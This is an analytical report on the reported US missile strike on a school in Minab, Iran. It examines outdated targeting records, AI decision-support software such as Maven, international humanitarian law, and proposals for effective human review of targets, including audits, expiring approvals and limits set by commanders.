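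The loss of staff is well documented, though its effect is not. The Pentagon founded its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to help commanders avoid harming civilians. The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre also dropped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

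The work these people did, or were meant to do, bears directly on the mistake because a 2022 strategy called for mapping where civilians were, in real time, before an attack. The Trump administration ended the strategy in 2025. Current and former officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some of them may be defending their own programme, and nobody has shown that the team at Central Command would have seen this target before the strike. Still, the size of the team affects how quickly it can check targets. If a basic look at each of 1,000 targets takes ten minutes, ten people can finish in about two working days, while one person needs four weeks.

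These explanations are mostly compatible. An old entry made the mistake possible, bypassing a warning let it through, and the cuts removed people who might have noticed it. Least is known about how much the software contributed.

### Which check would have caught the error

The times in this table are rough assumptions, not figures from the investigation.

| Check | What it would have revealed | Time for one target | Possible before the war? |
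|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the database entry | Nothing, since the entry was wrong | 1 minute | Yes |
| Search the unconnected intelligence tools | The analyst's note from 2019 | 5 minutes, with access | Yes, from 2019 |
| Examine a recent satellite image | The wall, the entrances and the play area | 10 minutes | Yes, from 2017 |
| Watch the site on several mornings | Children arriving | Several days | Yes |
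| Look again just before launch | Children, and perhaps parents outside | A few minutes, if a camera is free | No |

Ten minutes spent checking a recent image, which is independent evidence, would probably have been enough to catch the mistake. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, or one day's work for 21 analysts. Doing the same for all 13,000 targets of the first month would have taken about 2,170 hours, or a week's work for 54 analysts. If the school was the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, finding it would have taken those 167 hours of review.

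The check was harder than it looks in hindsight. Someone who knows the building is a school sees a playground, while a tired analyst on the three-hundredth image of the week may see a barracks with a yard. The earlier reviews also failed, though it is unclear whether the reviewers looked at images or only at the entry. The 2019 note is the best evidence that the change could be noticed without hindsight, because its author noticed it years before the strike.

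Almost all of this could have happened before the war. The wall had stood for more than ten years, so a check in January 2026 would still have been accurate at the end of February, and looking at satellite images gives an enemy no warning. If the building was among the hundreds of locations that planners added late, they still had weeks to check it. A staff that ran out of time could still have left targets with old intelligence off the first day's list. Waiting might have been a military disadvantage at an occupied base, because people and weapons can move once the bombing starts, but the building itself would still have been there the following week.

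The attackers chose when to start the war and how many targets to put on the opening list, so the enemy's speed did not force this mistake. Those two choices determined how much checking the attackers could do.

### What unnamed officials can prove about speed

Within two weeks of the strike, anonymous officials said that the United States had hit the school and that old intelligence was probably to blame. Outsiders can test this account, and missile footage and satellite images support it. As with Gaza, the many news reports may rely on the same few people. The New Arab and The Decoder openly repeat other outlets' reporting.

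The claim about "expediency" is harder to test because it describes why commanders acted as they did, and it comes from two people who may not have witnessed the decisions. Officials also have an interest in who gets blamed. An intelligence analyst may prefer to blame commanders who ignored a warning, and a commander may prefer to blame a database that somebody else maintained. The official who told CNN that the failures went back years spread responsibility more widely, which may be accurate but is also convenient for the people who approved the strike.

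Even if the two sources are right about the motive, more time might not have saved the school. The commanders might have used another week to add targets, or the analysts might have spent it rereading entries. One strike is also not enough to estimate an error rate. One known mistake in 1,000 targets is 0.1 percent, but other mistakes may have gone unnoticed, and there is no comparable figure from a slower campaign.

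Records could settle much of this. The targeting software may have logged when each warning appeared, how many targets had one, who bypassed the warnings and how long that person had the target's file open. Messages between staff and commanders might show whether anyone asked for more time and what answer they got. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether its unpublished report contains any of these details.

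## What law and policy require of a reviewer

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or approve an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The duty falls on the planners who decide how many targets to strike in a day as well as on the officer who approves each one. Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

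Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because of this last condition, a ten-year-old record of a building's use may help predict its present use but does not settle its legal status.

If there is doubt whether a school, a house or another normally civilian object is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it isn't. Article 50 has a similar rule for people. The presumption helps only once somebody has a doubt, and a reviewer who reads "missile store" in an apparently sound record has no reason to think the site is civilian. A warning that the record is old arguably creates a doubt, but if most targets carry that warning, commanders will be reluctant to treat them all as civilian. If software rates a man as 80 percent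 likely to be a fighter, there is plainly some doubt, but the treaty sets no probability above which the presumption stops applying.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but customary law still binds them. These are the rules that states generally follow because they consider themselves legally obliged to. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify likely to be customary, both in wars between states and in civil wars. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, writes that the United States accepts the general rule on precautions as custom. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says the definition of a military objective is also widely recognised as custom.

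The presumption of civilian status was more contested. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary international law included this presumption, but since 2023 it has recognised a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". A reviewer who relied in good faith on an out-of-date entry could satisfy that wording. The duty to verify demands more, because it can require the reviewer to find better information.

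### Haste and the meaning of "feasible"

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf points out that this makes the rule unusual, because a state can cite military disadvantage as a reason to omit a particular check, though not as a reason to bomb civilians deliberately. In Wolf's reading, a check is feasible if the civilian lives it saves outweigh the delay, the staff it requires, the danger to the military's own troops and the targets that get away. This test is close to the earlier formula for when a check is worth its delay, and it has the same weakness, since commanders rarely know the values.

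On Wolf's reading, the duty also depends on the quality of the software. Suppose a slower method would halve the number of wrong recommendations. If 200 in 1,000 are wrong, it removes 100 errors, but if only 10 are wrong, it removes five. The law could require the slower method in the first case and not in the second. An accurate system may therefore need less extra checking, if someone has measured its accuracy. Wolf lists measuring the rate of false positives as the first possible precaution, because the value of the others depends on it. Once someone lowers the cut-off, as officers described in Gaza, an earlier measurement no longer applies.

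Feasibility depends partly on the time available. An officer with 20 seconds can't send a drone to look. But the planners are bound too; otherwise, commanders could shrink their own duty by setting a faster schedule. The planners could have shortened the list, assigned more reviewers or begun a week later. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the obligation to obtain information can run up the chain of command, since senior commanders have options that junior ones lack. This reading fits the treaty's wording better than one that considers only the reviewer. Under it, a rushed schedule may excuse the reviewer but does not automatically excuse whoever chose it. Under Wolf's weighing, any real military value in haste would still count, but haste seldom has much value when the target is a building that will be there next week.

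Having faster software should, on balance, increase what the law requires of a military. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and have their forces use the technical means available to identify targets. If software cuts the time needed to find and examine a recent image from 30 minutes to two, checking 1,000 targets takes about 33 hours instead of 500, and commanders will find it much harder to argue that the check would take too long.

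The duty may also extend to the targeting software. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders who use such software must assess its reliability as well as the target. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says these platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. She considers it a separate breach of the duty if staff fed Maven outdated data without setting up those functions properly.

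Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that once very fast targeting becomes normal, people may judge what is "reasonable" by that pace and accept fewer precautions as all that was feasible. They do not think this would release armed forces from their obligations. They are predicting how a flexible standard could change, and they describe no court ruling that has accepted such a change.

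### Where in the process a person has to check

Wolf looks for every point at which a mistake can put a civilian on the target list and argues that the duty to verify applies at each one. Wolf uses the press account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming it is accurate.

The process starts with legal qualification, which means deciding what kinds of people or objects the force may lawfully attack, such as members of an armed group. Wolf finds little sign that states use AI for this, so lawyers and commanders have to apply the law as they did before. If they wrongly include the civilian police, each police officer will be treated as a lawful target even if the software makes no errors and the reviewer is diligent.

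The next step is classification, which means deciding whether a particular person or building belongs to the class. Much of the human work happens before the reviewer sees anything. Someone has to choose between a slower method that relies on people and a faster one that uses software, and decide which signs the software looks for. Many of these signs are proxies, such as frequent changes of phone, which do not make a person a lawful target but tend to occur among people who are.

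The designers must then decide how many of the signs a person must show to be marked as a fighter. In Wolf's example, a person who shows all of them is a fighter 99 percent of the time, but only half of the fighters show them all. Requiring only nine-tenths of the signs finds more fighters but also marks more civilians. Wolf wants a commander to quantify both effects before choosing.

The reviewer can then catch a wrong classification in two ways. The first is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer judges whether the proposal looks right after seeing it and some of the data behind it. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the software's whole calculation in the time available, and expects the test's value to depend on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how understandable the system is. The second is to apply a criterion the software has not yet used. The check reported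 from Gaza, that the target was male, is an example that shows how little an added criterion may catch. Even a better criterion would fail if the reviewer checked it against the same outdated file.

In the last step, identification and location, staff establish that the person or building they are about to hit is the one on the list. If software finds a man by following his phone, somebody has to consider who is carrying it. In an example from Wolf, staff carefully assess a factory as a lawful target, but pilots ordered to fly very high for their own safety cannot tell it apart from similar civilian factories, so the assessment does not protect civilians.

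These distinctions help explain the Minab attack. The 1999 attack on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a failure of identification, because the Americans bombed a different building from the one they meant to hit. In Minab they apparently hit the building on their list. According to Völkerrechtsblog, if the staff used Maven, the failure was in classification. A reviewer who confirmed only that the coordinates matched the target folder would have found nothing wrong.

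### Legal judgements on the Minab strike

The 2026 analyses largely agree that the verification was inadequate. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the duty to verify with the use of data that was years out of date, since the site was fixed and unclassified images showed its conversion. It treats the failure to verify as a separate violation from hitting a civilian building. Amnesty International, quoted by Common Dreams, found in March that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions. Kumar reports that more than 100 US-based international law experts wrote on 2 April that the strike "likely violates international humanitarian law".

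Interpretations differ on how the law treats an honest mistake. On its face, the rule against attacking civilian objects prohibits any attack on a target that turns out to be civilian. According to Just Security, the United States holds that an attacker complies with the rule if they reasonably believe, in good faith, that the target is not civilian. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on what the staff did to verify the target.

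There is sharper disagreement over whether anyone committed a war crime. In March, Just Security concluded that the known facts fell well short of one. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that recklessness can be enough, citing a 2003 judgement of the Yugoslavia tribunal that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". Kumar acknowledges that scholars are divided, and that in American military law "willfully" generally means deliberately.

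Bo is the most critical of the individual staff. She accepts that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but says a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure here was so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the staff neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. The public evidence in March was not enough to support this conclusion, because staff who never opened a recent image may have been badly careless without being aware of any particular risk.

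The UN fact-finding mission also concluded that the United States had been reckless. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes its finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which the mission considered worse than negligence. The mission also said the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials' accounts of an old database entry do not mention this. Both explanations could be true, but each would call for different checks. If a report about a commander prompted the strike, somebody had presumably considered this site individually, which would make missing the playground harder to excuse than if the site had been one entry among 1,000.

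Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that that law can't give the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack that kills civilians.

Evidence that emerged after the spring has strengthened the case for recklessness. According to Just Security's earlier analysis, commanders were unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' actions without evidence that someone had specifically warned them. CNN's sources said in July that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Those warnings at least alerted them to some risk. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a Sky documentary that analysts routinely told senior staff that records had gone years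 without review, and that the leadership considered this acceptable.

If he is right, the institution knew about the danger. Convicting an individual is harder, because the analyst who noticed the changes, the manager who tolerated the backlog and the commander who bypassed the warning may each have known only some of the facts. Just Security also overstates the test for commanders. It describes a requirement of knowledge or conscious disregard, which the Rome Statute applies to civilian superiors. For military commanders, the test is whether they knew or "should have known", although a subordinate must still have committed a crime.

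Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code more realistic. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that the person meant to hit a school. The code covers uniformed service members, so civilian analysts could not face this charge. The charge also depends on how precisely the duty is defined. If no rule tells reviewers to open a recent image, a reviewer who didn't open one can argue that they had no duty to do so.

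### What policy documents ask of the reviewer

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the best-known American policy on machines and force. The January 2023 version requires that weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate", which gives commanders flexibility but reviewers very little guidance.

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and excludes systems that are not weapons. It may cover a guided missile but probably not a separate program that drew up the target list. Its requirements for realistic testing, training and displays that operators can easily understand would suit decision-support software well, but they do not clearly apply to software such as Maven when it only makes recommendations.

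Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 covers decision support and focuses mainly on speed. Völkerrechtsblog quotes Hegseth's promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and build an "AI-first" force. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning software that does not quite do what its users intend. It aims to give the military new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It sets no comparable goal for the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers should catch.

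The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is more relevant to the reviewer's work. It covers military AI in general and calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not binding, and a state could claim to comply after giving its officers a single lecture. The results of the nine-country aircraft survey suggest that so little training might be worse than none.

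A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. That description excludes software that recommends a target and waits for approval, however quickly a person approves it. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules and gave the experts two years to draft them. The governments left open whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Unless the scope widens, the rules could restrict weapons that fire without approval but not apply to a headquarters that approves a target every 20 seconds.

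Witnesses raised this gap with members of Congress on 16 September 2026. Oliverio reports that they said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, because software is doing more of the work of identifying targets and leaving people less time to intervene. Their concern went beyond weapons that choose their own targets. In March, Human Rights Watch had called for a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants and what part AI plays in choosing targets.

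### Minimum times, second sources and records

A reviewer who wanted to know how much checking is enough would find few firm requirements in these texts.

| Text | Covers software that only recommends? | Minimum time | Second source | Record of what the reviewer examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, as part of any attack | None | Only where feasible and needed | None |
| US joint targeting doctrine | Yes | None | Review of intelligence from all sources | A target folder, but no log of what the reviewer opened |
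| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Mostly not | None | None | None |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | None | None | Auditable design and data, but no log of individual reviews |
| UN draft (2025) | No | None | None | None |

American doctrine comes closest to requiring a second source. According to Just Security, it directs targeting officers to review all types of intelligence rather than accept the existing label in a database. However, the doctrine does not specify how many of the sources must be independent. The Israeli military's published procedures are less strict, calling for more sources only where relevant.

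The most definite number is in an internal American rule, described by the former intelligence analyst, that requires staff to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years. The rule limits the age of a record but does not set the length of a review. If it covered the school in Minab, which had been walled off by 2016, a check should have been due by 2021 at the latest. The analyst said the agency fell far behind this schedule.

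There are good reasons not to set one minimum review time for every target. Völkerrechtsblog notes that no general set of measures applies before each strike, because each calls for different checks. A five-minute minimum would be too long for a launcher that is about to fire and might be too short for a building with a ten-year-old record. An officer could also meet the minimum by rereading the source the machine used, or by leaving the file open and doing something else. Once five minutes counts as enough, a careful officer who wants an hour may have more trouble getting it. An enemy who learned the figure would know how long a mobile crew could safely stay in one place.

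Requiring a second source has problems. Sometimes only one sensor can see the target, and troops under fire may have to act on what it shows. Staff who are short of sources might count two reports of the same intercepted call as separate sources. If the rule delayed a strike on a launcher aimed at a city, it could lead to more civilian deaths than it prevented.

Most of these objections concern fleeting targets. They are much weaker for fixed sites on a planned list, where the attacker controls the schedule, and a rule could cover only those sites. Such a rule would also provide a definite basis for a charge of dereliction.

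The case against compulsory records is weaker, since software can log which images a reviewer opened, and for how long, without taking the reviewer's time. Bo says better logging of decisions could help investigators and others trying to hold people to account. But a log would show only what was on the screen, and a tired reviewer can open a recent image and fail to notice the playground.

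## Ways to keep review effective at speed

Soldiers, officials and researchers have proposed several ways to get more protection out of the time reviewers have. Few of the proposals come with test results. Most are based on a past failure they might have prevented, on experiments in other settings, or on calculations.

### Early vetting and approvals that expire

An armed force can vet fixed targets in peacetime and give each approval an expiry date. When the date passes, the target comes off the strike list until somebody checks it again. Approval of a bridge could last for years, while a building on the edge of a town might need rechecking every six months. A report of a launcher's position might expire within the hour.

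Rechecking fixed sites takes little time. Suppose a force keeps 10,000 of them on its list and an analyst spends ten minutes on a recent image of each one every six months. That takes about 3,300 hours a year, the work of two full-time analysts. If 2 percent of the sites change use each year and the check catches every change, about 50 records will be out of date at any moment. If the force checks only every five years, the longest interval the American revalidation rule allows, about 500 will be.

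Expiry dates help reviewers catch changes since the last approval, such as a barracks that has become a school. They do much less to catch a site misidentified at the start, because a reviewer who looks only for changes will find none.

The United States already had a revalidation rule and software alerts for old intelligence before the Minab strike, but staff fell behind on revalidation and commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts. An expiry date therefore needs to block a strike rather than add another warning. Even a block can fail if a commander with 3,000 expired targets on the eve of a war orders staff to renew them all in an afternoon. Software could prevent renewal until someone has opened an image newer than the last one, but it can't ensure that the person examines it carefully.

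Effective review also requires people skilled in targeting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. The Decoder reports that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

### Longer reviews for riskier targets

Reviewers can also spend more time on targets near civilians and less on obvious military equipment. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues for slowing only decisions with irreversible consequences and accepts that missile defence has to run at machine speed. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would similarly require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares it with five other Senate bills and finds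 that they do not specify how much time a reviewer needs.

An invented example shows what sorting can gain. Software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the staff has 200 analyst-hours to review them. Two hundred of the targets are near civilians, and 80 of the errors are among them. The other 800 look like clear military objects and include the other 20 errors. If reviewers have independent evidence to look at, they catch 40 percent of errors when they spend 5 minutes on each target, 60 percent at 12 minutes and 90 percent at 40 minutes.

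Dividing the review time evenly gives each target 12 minutes. If reviewers sort the targets by risk, they can use the same total time to spend 40 minutes on each of the 200 targets near civilians and 5 minutes on each of the others.

| How the staff spends 200 hours | Errors missed near civilians | Errors missed elsewhere | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| By risk, with correct sorting | 8 | 12 | 20 |
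| By risk, with 40 errors near civilians sorted wrongly | 28 | 12 | 40 |

Correct sorting halves the missed errors without using any more time. In the last row, the sorting relies on the same labels the review is supposed to check. Forty of the wrong targets near civilians have labels that make them look like clear military objects, so they get 5 minutes each, and 40 genuine targets take their places in the long review. The total number of missed errors is then the same as under an even split, though slightly fewer of them are near civilians.

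If *h* of the 100 errors reach the long review, the staff misses 0.1*h* + 0.6(100 − *h*), or 60 − 0.5*h*. Sorting therefore beats an even split only if more than 40 of the errors get the long review. Choosing 200 targets at random would put about 20 errors in the long review and leave about 50 undetected, compared with 40 under an even split.

American practice before the Iran war seems to have had this weakness. Former military officials said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that people review planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they have computer vision compare old and new satellite images of the target in detail. A reviewer who had only old information and believed the Minab building was part of a base would have had little reason to request this comparison, which could have exposed the error.

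Staff can make the sorting more robust by using facts that don't depend on the label, such as the distance to the nearest house or the age of the latest image. A school recorded as a naval building would then qualify for a long review because the record is old. This works less well if most records on the list are old, since more targets would qualify for a long review than staff could handle.

### Software that cross-checks the records

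Software can compare every record with recent and older images, public maps and business listings, and flag disagreements for an analyst even when no one suspects an error. In Minab, it could have found several signs of the school. Online maps labelled it, and the blue and pink murals on its walls were bright enough to see from space, according to an AP report carried by TribLive. Albergotti notes that the school also appeared in a search of Iranian business listings.

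After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

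Even with the changes, Maven has a stated limit: it can't by itself correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. This limit has a good reason, since software that rewrote the official record could spread its own mistakes to every command. But a flag that stays inside Maven may be missed in the same way as the analyst's 2019 note, which was stored in a tool that the database didn't read. Another command could import the same old entry the next day. To prevent that, each flag would have to go to the agency responsible for the entry, with a deadline for answering and a block on the target until the agency answers.

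The comparison takes almost no staff time, but checking false alarms does. If the software flags 90 percent of the 50 outdated records in the list of 10,000 sites, and 5 percent of the sound ones, it raises about 540 flags, of which 45 are real. At ten minutes each, analysts need 90 hours to check the flags, compared with almost 1,700 hours to check every site. But 11 out of 12 flags are false, and people who see that many false alarms may start dismissing them unread.

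An enemy can also get a target wrongly flagged by editing a public map, for example to mark a missile store as a school. A disagreement with the map should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the target list.

Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said in a Bloomberg interview reprinted by Jewish World Review that AI does the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. This division of work is sensible, but the published evidence doesn't show how well it works. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security, though current software may do far better. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no sign of reduced harm in early American use in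 Somalia. Neither result concerns the cross-checks added in 2026, and Central Command has not said how many errors those catch.

### Whether automated checks only move the problem

Critics can object that an automated check needs checking too. Reviewers who approve whatever the first program recommends may just as easily approve whatever the second program passes. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. A second program may also repeat the first one's mistake, particularly if both take their labels from the same database.

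Two mediocre checks can catch more errors than a hurried person if they fail for unrelated reasons. In the earlier calculation, the 20-second glance let 90 of 100 errors through. Suppose one program compares each record with new imagery, another compares it with public maps, and each misses 30 percent of the errors. If their failures are independent, only 9 of the 100 errors get past both.

Real checks are seldom fully independent. For two checks that each miss a share *m* of the errors, the share that both miss is:

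*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two checks' failures, from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for identical ones. With *m* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.5, about 20 of the 100 errors get past both checks, the same as with the earlier half-hour human check. If the failures are identical, 30 get through, still far fewer than with the glance. Both checks would miss a new school that isn't on the maps and looks like a barracks from above.

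These programs still need a human reviewer. If each of them also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 correct recommendations, independently of the other, together they will produce about 180 flags, roughly half of them false. An analyst who spends 12 minutes on each flag needs 36 hours, and the result depends on how well the analyst does that work. The objection therefore holds against a force that treats a clean result from the software as approval, but it is weaker against one that uses the software to choose where people look, as long as somebody measures *m* and *r* instead of assuming them.

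### What the reviewer sees

Talbert describes a screen on which software highlights one building while aircraft run short of fuel, and calls the result a "triage trap". This differs from automation bias because the software has removed the other options before anyone looks. Reviewers can't question options they never see, so training them to be sceptical doesn't solve the problem.

Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other possible targets or its uncertainty. For the walled compound on the edge of town, the screen might show "missile store" as the likeliest explanation and "vehicle depot" as the second, with the date of the last confirmed visit beside both. This could prompt a reviewer to look for rows of passenger windows. It helps only if the software has some basis for suggesting a depot, which the old database entry alone doesn't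 provide.

In a training exercise, Talbert played on the enemy side, whose AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras. A man left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with his head lowered. The software ranked that camera's footage low because he didn't match what it had learned to look for. Another sensor later suggested that he had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert presents this as an illustration rather than proof. A confidence score on the first camera's footage would not have replaced the second sensor.

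Talbert also proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, so that the score doesn't influence it. The experiments give this mixed support. People in Holbrook's drone task committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Talbert's procedure also lets the analyst see the software's recommendation from the start. Hiding the software's label for the building as well would make the analyst's opinion more independent, but the analyst would have to identify the building unaided, which takes longer.

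Some of Talbert's other measures take less time. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and whoever authorises a strike should first state in one sentence why this target qualifies now. At one minute per sentence, 1,000 targets would take about 17 hours. This requirement may catch cases where the officer has no reason beyond the software's ranking. Talbert admits that people under pressure will find ways round such rules or follow them mechanically, and staff could easily end up pasting the same sentence into every file.

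Talbert would also keep the person who finds a target separate from the person who authorises the strike, as American practice for urgent targets already largely does. This requires more staff and adds some delay, and the second person still has to look at the evidence.

### Audits and planted errors

None of these measures shows how many errors reviewers miss. An armed force can find out by re-examining a random sample of approved targets or by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. Airport security uses the second method when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

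In an audit, a separate team re-examines a random sample of approved targets, taking longer on each and using sources the first reviewer didn't have. The rarer the errors, the more time the audit needs. If a team re-examines 300 approvals at 30 minutes each and finds no mistakes after working for 150 hours, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. In a campaign with 13,000 targets, that would mean about 130 wrong ones.

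Testing reviewers with planted errors measures only how often they catch mistakes, but it takes less time because every test case contains one. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, their real catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. With only 20 planted errors and 16 caught, the range is 58 to 92 percent, too wide to distinguish a good staff from a mediocre one. A hundred test cases at 12 minutes each take 20 hours, a tenth of the hours budgeted in the example above.

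The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, so they should include out-of-date records as well as mislabelled tanks. Planting errors in a live queue is dangerous because Maven can send firing orders as soon as somebody approves a target. The software would need to remove each test case before it could reach a firing unit. It is safer to run the tests during peacetime vetting or exercises.

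Testing reviewers with planted errors may also make them more careful, because it would give them a regular reason to keep checking. Volunteers in Parasuraman's experiment almost stopped checking software that made no mistakes. It is still unclear whether planted errors would keep reviewers careful over months of target review.

An audit also has to continue after the results look good. Israeli officers, for example, described a single check of Lavender's selections, which couldn't show how accurate the list was after the army lowered the cut-off.

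Some American bills move in this direction. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require evidence that AI systems for the use of force make no more errors than trained people, Just Security reports, so someone would have to measure the error rates of both. Text approved by a Senate committee would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A repository helps identify recurring causes, but it contains only the failures that someone noticed.

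### Fewer approvals per reviewer, or a slower campaign

A commander can protect review time by limiting how many targets one person may decide on in a shift. With a cap of 40 in eight hours, each target gets 12 minutes on average. A force that wants 1,000 decisions a day then has to provide 25 reviewers or accept fewer decisions. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. A cap makes that problem visible to the person who sets the pace, who might otherwise see only a steady flow of approvals.

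A cap on the number of targets reviewed does not by itself catch errors, since a reviewer can still rush through 40 targets in a morning. Caps also suit strikes on fixed targets better than defense against incoming missiles or support for troops under fire, so they need exceptions, which a commander in a hurry will be tempted to use widely.

Slowing the campaign gives reviewers more time for each target, as hiring more of them would. Spreading the first 1,000 targets over two days instead of one doubles the time for each. CSIS says the opening day's total was ten times what the United States could have managed before Maven, so at half the pace the attackers would still have struck five times as fast as was possible then. They would have lost some surprise and some mobile targets. Later days would have been easier to staff. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief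 digital and AI officer described strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of 500 a day, which 13 reviewers could handle under the cap.

Staff whose labour the software saves could review targets instead. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite a rough comparison in which Maven saved the labour of 1,980 people. If a tenth of those people were assigned to review, they could spend 95 minutes of staff time on each of 1,000 targets a day. Many of them would first need training as analysts.

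*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes temporarily suspending a targeting system in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Such evidence would also lead to an independent review of the data and a public explanation. The proposal is modeled on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once a service fails more often than agreed.

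Such a rule could stop the cause of one mistaken strike from leading to a second, though it can't prevent the first. After Minab, it might have paused strikes on fixed targets with old records while letting missile defence continue. But it would also give an enemy a reason to invent civilian deaths, and a command that knew an admission would halt its campaign might take longer to admit a mistake. Both problems are smaller if an outside body decides when the evidence is credible.

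### Commanders' limits inside the software

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, propose that commanders build their intentions and limits into the software before an operation. They call this model Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. They argue that by the time software requests a person's approval, it may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person little choice, but that having people approve every intermediate step would lose the speed advantage.

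A commander might, for instance, bar the software from proposing a building within 300 metres of houses unless it has an image less than a week old. That rule could have kept the school in Minab off the target list. Such rules take time to write and test beforehand, but almost none to apply to each target. They catch mistakes that someone foresaw and could express in terms the software can measure.

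In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano proposed giving software more freedom to sort intelligence while requiring people to evaluate and approve target designation and engagement. They conceded that this causes delay but argued that the delay allows more accurate judgement. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they added mandatory human checkpoints when an operation crosses set escalation thresholds, deeper human involvement when risk is high, and decision logs that auditors can inspect.

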